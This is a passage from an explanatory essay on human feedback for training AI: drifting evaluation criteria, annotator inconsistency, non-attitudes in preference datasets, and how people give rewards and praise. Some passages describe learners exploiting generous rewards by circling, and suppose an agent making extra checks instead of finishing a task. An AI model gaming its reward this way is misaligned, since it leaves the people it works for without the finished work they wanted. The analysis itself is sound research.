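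People may also lower their standard to what the model can do. *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) studied music students who used a program called the Wekinator to train gesture-controlled instruments. Twelve of 21 students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because the model didn't learn what they had planned or because it did something unexpected that they liked. Only the first reason involves settling for less, and the paper doesn't give separate counts for the two.

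Researchers also observed that users tried to adjust "the cost function itself to favor the model", meaning they changed how much each mistake mattered. A musician can do this by practising the gestures that the model recognises and leaving out the rest. This is sensible if nobody else will play the instrument. It is harder to defend when a developer or annotator stops objecting to a chatbot's mistakes because the chatbot always makes them, since not all of its users will learn how to avoid triggering them.

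Standards can also rise with a model's ability. A professional cellist in the same research trained a model to distinguish three bowing speeds and, when it worked well, decided to try five.

Third, people may overfit their criteria to the outputs they happen to see. Szymanski and colleagues asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for three tasks in nutrition or algebra. For each task, participants first wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then read three responses from different models and added or refined criteria. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw the responses, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Some new criteria described what a response had already done. For example, after reading a response that began by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, one dietitian wrote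 that answers should state right away whether a product is an ideal choice.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, but their experiment can't distinguish the two. The dietitians may have always valued plain answers and needed an example to remind them, or they may have mistaken features of the three responses they saw for signs of quality. Both explanations predict much the same criteria because all participants working on a task saw the same responses. Researchers could distinguish them by showing different responses to two randomly chosen groups and then having both judge the same new set. The groups should largely agree if people are learning what they want, but each should favour the features of the responses it saw first if they are overfitting.

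Szymanski and colleagues also had five language models write criteria. After reading the responses, the models mostly described what the responses already contained, and unlike the people, they didn't add criteria for missing or incorrect information. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and were given simple instructions, so current ones may do better. But a developer who shows a model some responses before having it write a rubric risks turning patterns in those responses into requirements.

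The record of a changed criterion often doesn't show why it changed. The two developers who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that "all" was too strict, or they may have given up on getting it. Researchers could find out by showing them outputs from a better model, in which every name is a proper noun. If the developers then wanted "all" again, they had given up on it rather than decided it was too strict.

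Practice does not guarantee better criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria they were given, but not necessarily more accurate. They reinterpreted some criteria, confused others, and sometimes valued length and apparent effort above factual accuracy.

### Two standards in one dataset

Suppose an annotator compares 1,000 pairs of responses. In 600 of them, one response is better by any standard. Each of the other 400 has a long, thorough response and a short one that simply answers the question. At first the annotator prefers the thorough responses. After 500 pairs, the annotator decides the extra detail is padding and starts to prefer the short ones.

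If the 400 pairs are evenly spread, the long and short responses each win 200. The Bradley-Terry formula turns an even split into a gap of zero, so the reward model learns that length and detail don't matter, which the annotator never believed. The reward model can predict the 600 easy pairs but does no better than chance on the other 400, so it agrees with the annotator's current standard about 80% of the time.

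A later change is worse because more of the labels follow the old standard. If the annotator switches after 700 pairs, they choose the long response in 280 of the 400 pairs and the short one in 120. The best-fitting gap is then $\ln(280/120)$, or about 0.85 points in favour of the long response. A reward model that always picks the long response in these pairs agrees with 880 of the 1,000 labels, so it will appear 88% accurate if the developer tests it on further labels with the same mixture of standards. By the annotator's current standard, it is right on only the 600 easy pairs, or 60%.

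The order of the prompts can make things worse. If the first 500 pairs were all medical questions and the rest were about programming, the reward model could learn that people want long answers about medicine and short ones about code. The labels would fit this rule and wouldn't show that the annotator had come to prefer shorter answers over time. Shuffling the prompts would keep the reward model from learning this false difference between subjects, though the annotator's preferences would still drift.

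Comparisons are more reliable than separate scores when an annotator becomes stricter or more lenient about everything. A stricter annotator might give each response one point less than before, but would still prefer the same response in each pair. Only a change in priorities, such as from thoroughness to brevity, reverses the preference.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses this property in a system where people score an artificial agent's behaviour while it acts. Because people's standards shift during a session, the method compares only scores given close together. It turns ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds, into 45 comparisons, assuming that the person's standard hardly changes in that time. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the method records no preference. Comparing only nearby scores removes most of the effect of a slow change in strictness, but a change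 in priorities would still make early comparisons conflict with late ones.

### Evidence from annotators and AI judges

Developers know that annotators may drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data, alongside a bias toward longer answers. Measurements of it are harder to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) documents annotators scoring similar items inconsistently, but they could do so without their standards having changed. The evidence for drift in paid annotators' preference labels therefore keeps the grade "shown only in similar tasks". Written instructions may make drift rarer than it was among the EvalGen developers, but an annotator told to prefer the more helpful response can still change their idea of helpfulness.

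One study offers more direct evidence about AI judges that developers adjust to match human ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, though nobody had told participants it would be. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI judge to match the participants' ratings and used it to pick the AI-generated ideas for the second round.

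The participants' average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for this rise, the apparent gains from adjusting the judge disappeared. They conclude that tuning a system to ratings collected at one moment can produce improvements that don't last.

This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the participants as a group may not have become more generous. Correcting for such an uncertain figure also makes any real improvement hard to detect. Room for improvement was limited too, because on average almost three of the six ideas in the second round had already appeared in the first. The safest reading is that the gains were too small to distinguish from a change in the raters. Zhang and colleagues could notice this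 only because of the repeated idea.

They also estimated how much weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, and found that these weights stayed stable. If this holds for other kinds of judgement, much of the drift that affects ratings should not affect comparisons. But three weeks is short, and the participants were researchers rating ideas in their own fields, where they may already have known what they valued. Someone judging a new kind of model output has had less chance to form priorities.

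Once a developer has adjusted an AI judge to match a set of human ratings, it keeps applying that standard even if the raters' criteria later change. It may also lack criteria for failures that nobody had seen at the time. Shankar and colleagues expect any change to the model or the prompt to make the criteria drift again, because people's criteria depend on the outputs they see. One developer in their study wondered whether keeping the tests up to date would mean repeating the entire process.

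The judge's standard can also change when a developer replaces the underlying model or edits the scoring instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to distinguish such a change from a change in the system being evaluated. In one of its tests, the judging model stays the same but receives stricter instructions, including one to choose the lower score when unsure between two. A developer who didn't know about the edit would see scores fall and might blame the product. Having the old and new judges score the same stored responses would expose the difference.

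### Remedies

The EvalGen study suggests that people should grade some outputs before they fix their criteria. Two of the nine developers chose to do this, grading five to ten outputs first. Both found it very useful, and one discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. A third developer, who had started with the criteria, said afterwards that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But people kept refining their criteria as they graded more, so grading first didn't end the drift.

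*ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that helps programming instructors check AI-written feedback before students see it. An instructor starts with an individual case by correcting one piece of feedback, and the program infers a rule about when to make the same kind of correction. The instructor then applies the rule to other students' work, sees where it goes wrong and refines it. Sixteen instructors used both this program and an alternative based on criteria in ordinary language. With ValiAssist, the resulting feedback met 91% of the instructors' own criteria, compared with 57% for the alternative. Instructors also repaired faulty criteria correctly 77% of the time, compared with 32%.

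The differences are large, but the two programs also expressed rules in different forms, so starting from cases may not explain all of the improvement. Tang and colleagues also measured success by the instructors' own criteria, so an instructor who had overfitted to a few cases would still score well.

Writing down some criteria in advance guards against this. The experts in Szymanski and colleagues' study often set out their specialist knowledge before seeing any responses. Dietitians, for example, gave limits for added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. A team could therefore ask experts for criteria first, then have people grade responses from several models and revise the list. If the team keeps both lists, it can check whether each change came from someone learning something, giving up on something or copying something.

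After a person's criteria change, their old labels need to be rechecked. Amershi and other collaborators added an undo function and a visible history to CueFlik, the image-search program. People used these to revise their input and trained better models in the same amount of time, according to a 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues. One participant compared working without them to typing without a backspace key.

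Regrading costs more when the labels are comparisons of long texts. At a dollar or more a label, regrading the first half of the 1,000 pairs would cost at least $500. Structured labelling could make this cheaper. If the annotator had tagged the difficult pairs "thorough against brief", only the 200 tagged pairs in the first half would need regrading. Nobody seems to have tested such tags on preference labels. Regrading also helps only if the latest standard is the best one. If the annotator has merely become used to the model's faults, regrading would replace the more demanding labels with lenient ones.

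If developers number each version of the instructions and store that number with every label, they can at least separate the standards later. Anyone training a reward model can then leave out or regrade labels made under an old version. *DynamicLabels* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to compare versions before choosing one. The researchers interviewed eight people who had built sets of categories for machine learning and found that even those with expert help needed several rounds of revision. In their program, crowdworkers sort a sample using a draft set of categories and also invent their own. The developer can then see how many items each version covers and how often workers disagree. In the paper's illustration, the draft covers all 200 images but produces 50 conflicts. One revision reduces the conflicts to 20 but leaves ten images without a category, while another covers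 every image with 25 conflicts.

But a version number records only the changes that someone writes down. In the EvalGen study, two developers had a rule against hashtags. One would accept "Nike" without the symbol, while the other, after grading several outputs, wanted the model to leave out the name too. The second developer's understanding of the rule had changed, but EvalGen's test still checked only for the symbol.

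Repeated items can catch changes like this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. A developer could do both by mixing some early pairs into later batches, as Zhang and colleagues did with their repeated idea. If the annotator in the example saw 50 of the early pairs again, about 20 would be of the difficult kind, and the annotator's preference would switch from long to short in all of these, whereas random mistakes would go in both directions. The check works best if annotators don't recognise the pairs, since some may otherwise repeat their earlier answer to stay consistent, as one of the EvalGen developers did.

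## How consistent people are when they judge the same thing twice

Repeated pairs also let a developer measure test-retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same judgement when shown the same item again later. This differs from agreement between people, which developers measure by giving one item to several annotators. Two annotators with firm but opposite views on whether a chatbot should sound warm would repeat their own answers every time and never agree with each other. Annotators who contradict themselves hardly ever agree with each other, because they can match only by luck.

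To interpret a disagreement, developers need to know both how often annotators agree with each other and how often each annotator gives the same answer twice. If annotators disagree but each is consistent, they probably want different things from the model or understand the instructions differently. If each annotator's own answers change, they may not have settled views to reconcile.

### A figure few researchers report

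Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported test-retest agreement, though the measure would not have applied to many of the others. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. Most of those that gave enough detail had people judge the items again within the same session, when they may have remembered their first answers. Two papers compared different intervals between judgments, and in both, people were less consistent after longer intervals.

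The researchers then asked crowdworkers to label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included deciding whether a message was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. The 16 people who finished both rounds repeated their own label 74.2% of the time on average, while any two of them agreed 66.7% of the time. Both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary texts, because the researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

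The 16 people disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier judgments 25.8% of the time. If they had all shared the same views and the same doubts about each text, two people would have disagreed as often as one person disagreed with an earlier judgment, which is 25.8% of the time. On this rough estimate, about three-quarters of the disagreement between people would have occurred without any lasting difference between them.

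Everyone was inconsistent, not just a few careless people. The least consistent person repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%, and chance alone would produce much of that difference.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two figures to find out why people disagree about a text. They expected a text to be a matter of opinion if people were consistent but differed from one another, and ambiguous or difficult if people also contradicted themselves. To test this, two researchers labelled each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two rarely agreed with each other, and the labels they settled on did not predict how consistent the annotators had been.

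Raw percentages can also overstate how consistent people are when one answer is much more common than the others. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied "rather than", a phrase that language models overuse. Two of them read about 1,000 sentences containing it and marked the ones that annoyed them. They agreed on 88% of the sentences, but because each marked fewer than one in ten, they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. One marked 91 sentences and the other marked 66, with only 19 in common. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18. When a developer asks people to choose between two responses and shuffles which comes first, chance agreement is 50%, so the percentages are easier to interpret.

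### Ten people, three days apart

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports one of the few measurements of how consistently people judge language-model responses. People compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both responses in a pair, but it had access to facts about the person, such as their habits and recent activities, for only one of them. People chose from five options, ranging from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

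Ten people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They had originally preferred one response in 75 comparisons, and they preferred the same one again in 51 of these (68.0%). They repeated their preference in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called the response much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it only slightly better.

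These judges were very well placed, since they were rating answers to their own questions. The researchers had also selected pairs of responses that differed substantially, which should have made choosing easier. But with only 75 comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the real uncertainty is greater because all the comparisons came from the same ten people. A gap as large as the one between strong and slight preferences would occur by chance about one time in six. The researchers nevertheless excluded slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model.

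Although the study is small, it is enough to grade inconsistency as "shown in language-model feedback". It is weaker evidence of how inconsistent paid annotators are, because they judge other people's questions under written instructions.

### From agreement to error

Suppose a person really prefers one response in each pair, and that each judgement independently has a probability $e$ of picking the other one. Two judgements agree if both are right or both are wrong, so test-retest agreement is

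$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Setting $A$ to 0.68 gives $e = 0.2$. (The other solution, 0.8, would mean that people usually pick the response they like less.) Out of 100 pairs, the person is right both times on 64, wrong both times on 4, and inconsistent on 32. So people who change their answer about a third of the time may be wrong only a fifth of the time, because an error in either judgement can cause a mismatch.

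Solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

This puts the error rate at about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The plausible range for the overall figure, 57% to 78%, corresponds to error rates from 31% down to 13%.

A reward model can match people's labels more often than people match their own, because when people judge twice, either judgement can be wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences, "approaching the test-retest consistency of 73.9%". By the formula, a model that always predicted what people really preferred would match about 85% of the labels, so the reported model has more room to improve than the comparison with 73.9% suggests.

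The same numbers could also arise without any mistakes, if people with a mild preference sometimes choose the other response. A person who would choose response A 80% of the time also agrees with themselves 68% of the time, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.4 points between the two responses' scores. On this reading, strong preferences correspond to a gap of about 1.7 points and slight ones to about 0.9, and the developer can use how often people change their minds to estimate how strong a preference is.

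### When the calculation fails

Calculating an error rate from how often people repeat their judgments assumes that their errors are independent. A stable bias breaks this assumption and makes people look more reliable than they are. An annotator who always picks the longer response, for example, will agree with themselves 100% of the time. Suppose instead that an annotator has this bias in only 20 of 100 pairs, where the shorter response is better, and errs independently 20% of the time in the other 80. They will repeat all 20 biased choices and about 54 of the others, for an agreement of 74%. The formula then gives an error rate of 15%, but 36% of the labels are wrong.

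Drift has the opposite effect and makes the estimated error rate too high. Suppose an annotator makes no mistakes but starts to prefer brevity to thoroughness between the two sessions, and so reverses 32 of 100 choices. Agreement is again 68%, and the formula gives a 20% error rate for each session, even though every label matched the annotator's standard that day. The direction of the changes can reveal drift, as it did for most of the experts who repeated 81.7% of their web-page labels.

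The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If an annotator has a firm preference in 36 out of 100 pairs and picks at random in the other 64, they will make the same choice again in all 36 and in about half of the 64, which also gives 68%. So the same figure could come from someone who is fairly reliable on every pair or from someone who has no preference in almost two-thirds of them.

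Finally, the formula allows only two answers, whereas the ten returning participants could also choose "about the same". A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" therefore counted as a disagreement, just as a reversal did. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person saw a tie where another made a definite choice. If the same share applied to the 24 changed judgements in the October study, only nine would be reversals. People would then have agreed with themselves in 51 of the 60 comparisons where they made a definite choice both times, or 85%, and the error rate would be 8% instead of 20%. This is only an illustration, because disagreements between people may not follow the same pattern as changes in one person's judgement.

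### Answers without an opinion behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to argue that much of what looks like error in preference data comes from people who had no settled preference to report.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions again months later, their answers on several issues had little relation to their earlier ones. An answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. People may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the distribution of answers in a survey.

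A constructed preference is formed when a person is asked for it, based on whatever is salient at the time. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same thing. They may also choose A over B and then rate B higher on a scale. Such answers are still informative because they show what someone cares about with a particular consideration in mind, but they may change when the person thinks of something else.

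People can also interpret a criterion differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could make the same judgements both times, so test-retest agreement would not reveal the problem. Developers would have to ask annotators how they understand the word, or look for groups of people who respond to it differently.

The distinctions matter because each case needs a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask a better question where people construct their preferences, and clarify the instructions where people read them differently. They would preserve the disagreement where consistent people want different things. They accept that many comparisons, especially those with an obvious difference in quality, rest on stable preferences. They are concerned with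 judgements about values, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in an existing dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. It contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening message, saw responses from up to four models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. They then continued with the model they had rated highest, which produced two responses at every later turn. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a response good.

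Ghafouri and colleagues found that scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the message, response and model were all identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers attributed four other cases to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

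These 44 cases do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for inconsistency. In the larger set of 683 pairs, only 136, or one in five, had scores more than 15 points apart. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar prompts, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The 56.4% seems to come from a different set of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. If that set includes different responses to the same prompt, people had good reason to score them differently.

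The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference about it. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were put in this category, and the researchers cite this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But the pattern partly results from how they assigned the categories, because they used the type of content to do so.

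It is also doubtful that all 44 are judgements made at different times. A model can easily produce the same short reply twice in one turn, and the participant would then see both copies together. In one published example, a participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to a reply to a thank-you message. The reply mentions "investing your money", which is so specific that the model is unlikely to have written it again in another conversation. In four of the nine published examples, one of the scores is exactly 50, the middle of the scale. If the sliders start there, some people may have scored one copy and left the other slider alone, in which case the different scores wouldn't show that their judgement was inconsistent.

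### The same request in other words

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find seven pairs of similar requests. One researcher then judged that the requests in three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, while in the other four pairs, one request was clearly worse.

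For the three equivalent pairs, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 47 of 281 cases (16.7%). In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such differences as constructed preferences, because people seem to have reacted to the wording.

The results differed across the three pairs, however. Only 5% of people gave widely different ratings to two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. The share was 24% for the reactor requests, but the first averaged 80 and the second 65. People may have had a reason to see the first as worse, since it mentions "ignoring alarms", while the second mentions maximising "reactor power output", which sounds more like engineering than sabotage. The third pair asks how to find weaknesses in an app. The averages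 were almost identical, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. This looks more like wavering, since the difference in wording didn't shift the ratings in either direction overall.

Without exact repeats, there is no way to know how much of this the wording caused. Some people might have changed their rating by 30 points even if they had seen the same sentence again. Researchers could find out by repeating some requests word for word, rephrasing others, and comparing how much the ratings change.

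Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent people skew the overall verdict. They sorted the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with a random selection of requests. People whose ratings varied less by this measure rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average. According to the abstract, removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

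The appendix gives smaller numbers. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with groups drawn from all annotators, groups from the more consistent half reached the opposite verdict on 17 requests, and groups from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the dataset has 150 requests, 17 is about 11%, and the two counts together are roughly 18.6%.

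The measure itself is a bigger problem, because requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Asking where a chief executive went to college and asking for a stranger's home address both concern privacy. Rating the first at 5 and the second at 80 is sensible, but the difference counts toward inconsistency under this measure, while someone who rates every privacy request at 70 looks consistent. This alone could explain why the "consistent" people were stricter. Filtering by this measure would also make the dataset stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

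### Careless people or better statistics

A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of content. This rules out people who never read anything, but it is less convincing against ordinary skimming, because someone can pass an attention check and still score a greeting carelessly when the score doesn't seem to matter. One participant gave 91 to a response that only repeated their own message, which the researchers attributed to confusion or inattention.

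Removing a few bad annotators would probably not help, though. Ghafouri and colleagues found no distinct group of unreliable people in PluriHarms, and traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers also differed little in how consistent they were, so if carelessness is the cause, most people are careless some of the time.

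Another objection is that statisticians can already account for unreliable labels by extending the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a separate error rate for each annotator and each item. A reward model would then learn less from judgements of greetings than from judgements of essays. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an error rate does not distinguish someone who has no opinion from someone whose opinion depends on the wording, although the developer should treat them differently. They add that the errors tend toward leniency, which standard models of noise handle badly.

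The first reply is stronger because a statistical model can give a confusing question less weight but can't rewrite it. The second reply relies on the doubtful measure of consistency within themes. Ghafouri and colleagues also concede part of the objection, accepting that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. They want to exclude cases where there is no preference, or where the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which response came first.

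An experiment could test whether people judge the same pair inconsistently because they are careless or because they have no opinion. Researchers could show two groups the same repeated pairs, give both groups a "no preference" button, and pay one group more to take its time. If carelessness causes the inconsistency, the better-paid group should be more consistent. If people lack opinions, the extra time should make little difference and many should press the button.

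Developers can start measuring consistency before they settle this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to estimate the consistency of a whole dataset but not to judge individuals. With 20 repeats, someone whose true agreement is 75% could easily score 60% or 90%.

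*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines contracts that tie annotators' pay to how often they give the same answer when shown an item again, which saves paying experts to check their work. Such a contract would encourage care, but it would also reward people for remembering their earlier answers or for adopting a rule that is easy to repeat, such as always choosing the longer response.

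## What people mean by praise, correction and preference

Consistent feedback can still mislead a developer who misinterprets it. Suppose a dog that usually tramples the flowerbeds stops at their edge, and its owner says "good dog". The owner could mean that stopping there is right, that it is better than usual, or that the dog should carry on toward the path. A developer has to build one of these meanings into the learning algorithm.

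The usual assumption, taken from reinforcement learning, is that a program should treat a person's feedback as points to collect. In reinforcement learning, the program receives a number after each action and learns to get the highest total it can over time. Normally a programmer writes the rule that produces the numbers, but with human feedback a person supplies them directly.

### Praise for what comes next

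In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz and Breazeal found that people use rewards to guide a learner's next action as well as to judge its last one. Amershi and colleagues describe the experiment from the pair's fuller 2008 account. People taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. They dragged the mouse one way to reward it and the other to punish it, with longer drags for stronger feedback, and could also attach feedback to an object. The instructions made clear that they couldn't tell the robot what to do next, but people still rewarded objects they wanted it to pick up, such as an empty bowl within reach.

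In Thomaz and Breazeal's experiment, people sometimes praised an object, such as a bowl, to tell a robot to use it next. The algorithm treated this as praise for whatever the robot had just done. If the robot had just put an egg in the wrong place, praise for the bowl would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers then changed the program so that people could guide the robot directly, and it learned significantly better. Chatbot users may create the same confusion when they give a thumbs-up to an outline to mean "now write it".

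People also praise more than they punish. According to Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), 16 of Thomaz and Breazeal's 18 participants gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the robot was generally at its worst. Among 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, Knox and Stone found that 45 gave more reward than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Trainers mostly praised even the eight Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

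### How praise can keep a learner from its goal

Generous praise can make a program avoid what its trainer wants. Suppose a trainer gives a robot one point for each step along a path and five points for reaching the goal, which ends the session. If the robot can also earn a point per step by walking in a circle, six steps of circling earn more than finishing. A robot that values all future points equally will therefore never finish. A bigger prize doesn't help, because 51 steps of circling earn more than a prize of 50 points.

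Programmers can make a robot care less about later points by using a discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. A point that arrives one step later counts as $\gamma$ points, a point two steps later as $\gamma^2$, and so on. Circling forever is then worth

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.8, circling is worth five points, the same as reaching the goal. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, circling is worth 100 points and the robot keeps going round. It heads for the goal only if $\gamma$ is below 0.8.

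Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. To see how often it occurs, they trained a program separately on records of the rewards 19 people had given in the car task, using various discount factors. When the program valued all future reward equally, the car ended up never reaching the top of the hill with any of the 19 records. With a discount factor of 0.99, it failed with 18. In all 19 cases the failing car collected more predicted reward than a car that considered only immediate reward.

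But these people had originally trained a program that considered only immediate reward, so they had no reason to avoid rewarding circles. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 other people train a robot in a small maze, each with one of five discount factors. The more weight the robot gave to future reward, the fewer people succeeded. Some noticed the problem and tried to adapt, including one who reported that only the punishment key worked. But 35 of the 42 still left at least one circle that earned a net reward, including half of those who had punished more than they praised.

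Knox and Stone concluded that a program should consider only the immediate reward people give, at least in tasks that end at a goal. But a robot trained this way learns which step to take in each place, not what the steps are for, so it can't find another route if something blocks the path. Knox and Stone later reduced the problem by letting the task continue after the goal. Suppose the robot returns to the start each time it reaches the goal, and a five-step trip earns one point for each of the first four steps and five for the last. Repeated trips then earn an average of 1.8 points per step, while circling without reaching the goal earns only one.

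In ordinary preference training, the reward model scores a whole response once, so a chatbot can't raise its score by repeating steps. But the problem could return if a developer had people approve each step of a long task and added up the approvals. A program might then get a higher total by making another sensible check than by finishing the work.

### Rewards as messages

Rewarding every good step makes sense if a reward is a message that the step was correct. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people use rewards as messages or as incentives. Participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. They gave feedback on a slider that ran from an electric shock, through scolding and praise, to treats.

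In the first experiment, each of 24 dogs took a single step, so the researchers could see how each participant responded to every possible move. Thirty-six of 39 participants gave feedback that a dog could exploit by walking in circles. The researchers also asked participants whether a dog would welcome combinations such as two scoldings and three words of praise. They counted a circle only if the participant's answers implied that a dog would find it worthwhile, so the result doesn't depend on how many points a scolding is worth.

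Fifteen participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, perhaps because they wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. So even when people use a treat to communicate, they may mean that the move was right or only that the dog is allowed to be there.

In a later experiment, 180 people used feedback to train dogs controlled by six different algorithms. Four of the algorithms were designed to collect as much reward as possible, while the other two used each reward as evidence of what the trainer wanted. Nearly all the dogs learned to keep to the path, but only those with the last two algorithms consistently went into the house. The others walked up and down the path collecting rewards, and their trainers didn't reduce the rewards in response. All six algorithms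 could learn the task from a simulated trainer that gave a reward only for entering the house and punished mistakes.

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing people with an ideal teacher. They proved that a teacher who knows exactly how the algorithm works can teach every learner in a large family equally fast, in about 11 steps on average in their task. People had more success with learners that changed a lot after each reward and gave little weight to future rewards. Showing people how each possible reward would change the learner's internal values helped only slightly. This suggests that building a learner that fits people's habits is easier than explaining an unsuitable one to them.

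### Praise for improvement

The same action can also earn praise or punishment depending on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers showed participants all three behaviours and told them which kind of dog they had.

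The dog behaved as described on its first two attempts, whatever feedback it received. On the third, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback people gave for the first step of this attempt, on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats).

| How the dog behaved before | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
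| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when the dog had previously been bad and to punish it otherwise. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups could easily be due to chance. Individuals also varied widely, and the low mean after bad behaviour shows that some people punished the step even when it was an improvement.

MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, where a policy is the learner's current way of choosing actions. An algorithm that ignored this dependence would treat the three groups' feedback as noisy measurements of one value and average it to about −6, which would discourage a bad dog from improving.

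They argue that such feedback is useful if an algorithm interprets it correctly, and that a quantity called the advantage describes it well. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total reward that a learner can expect from situation $s$ if it carries on with its current policy $\pi$. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be what it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then carries on as usual. The advantage of the action is

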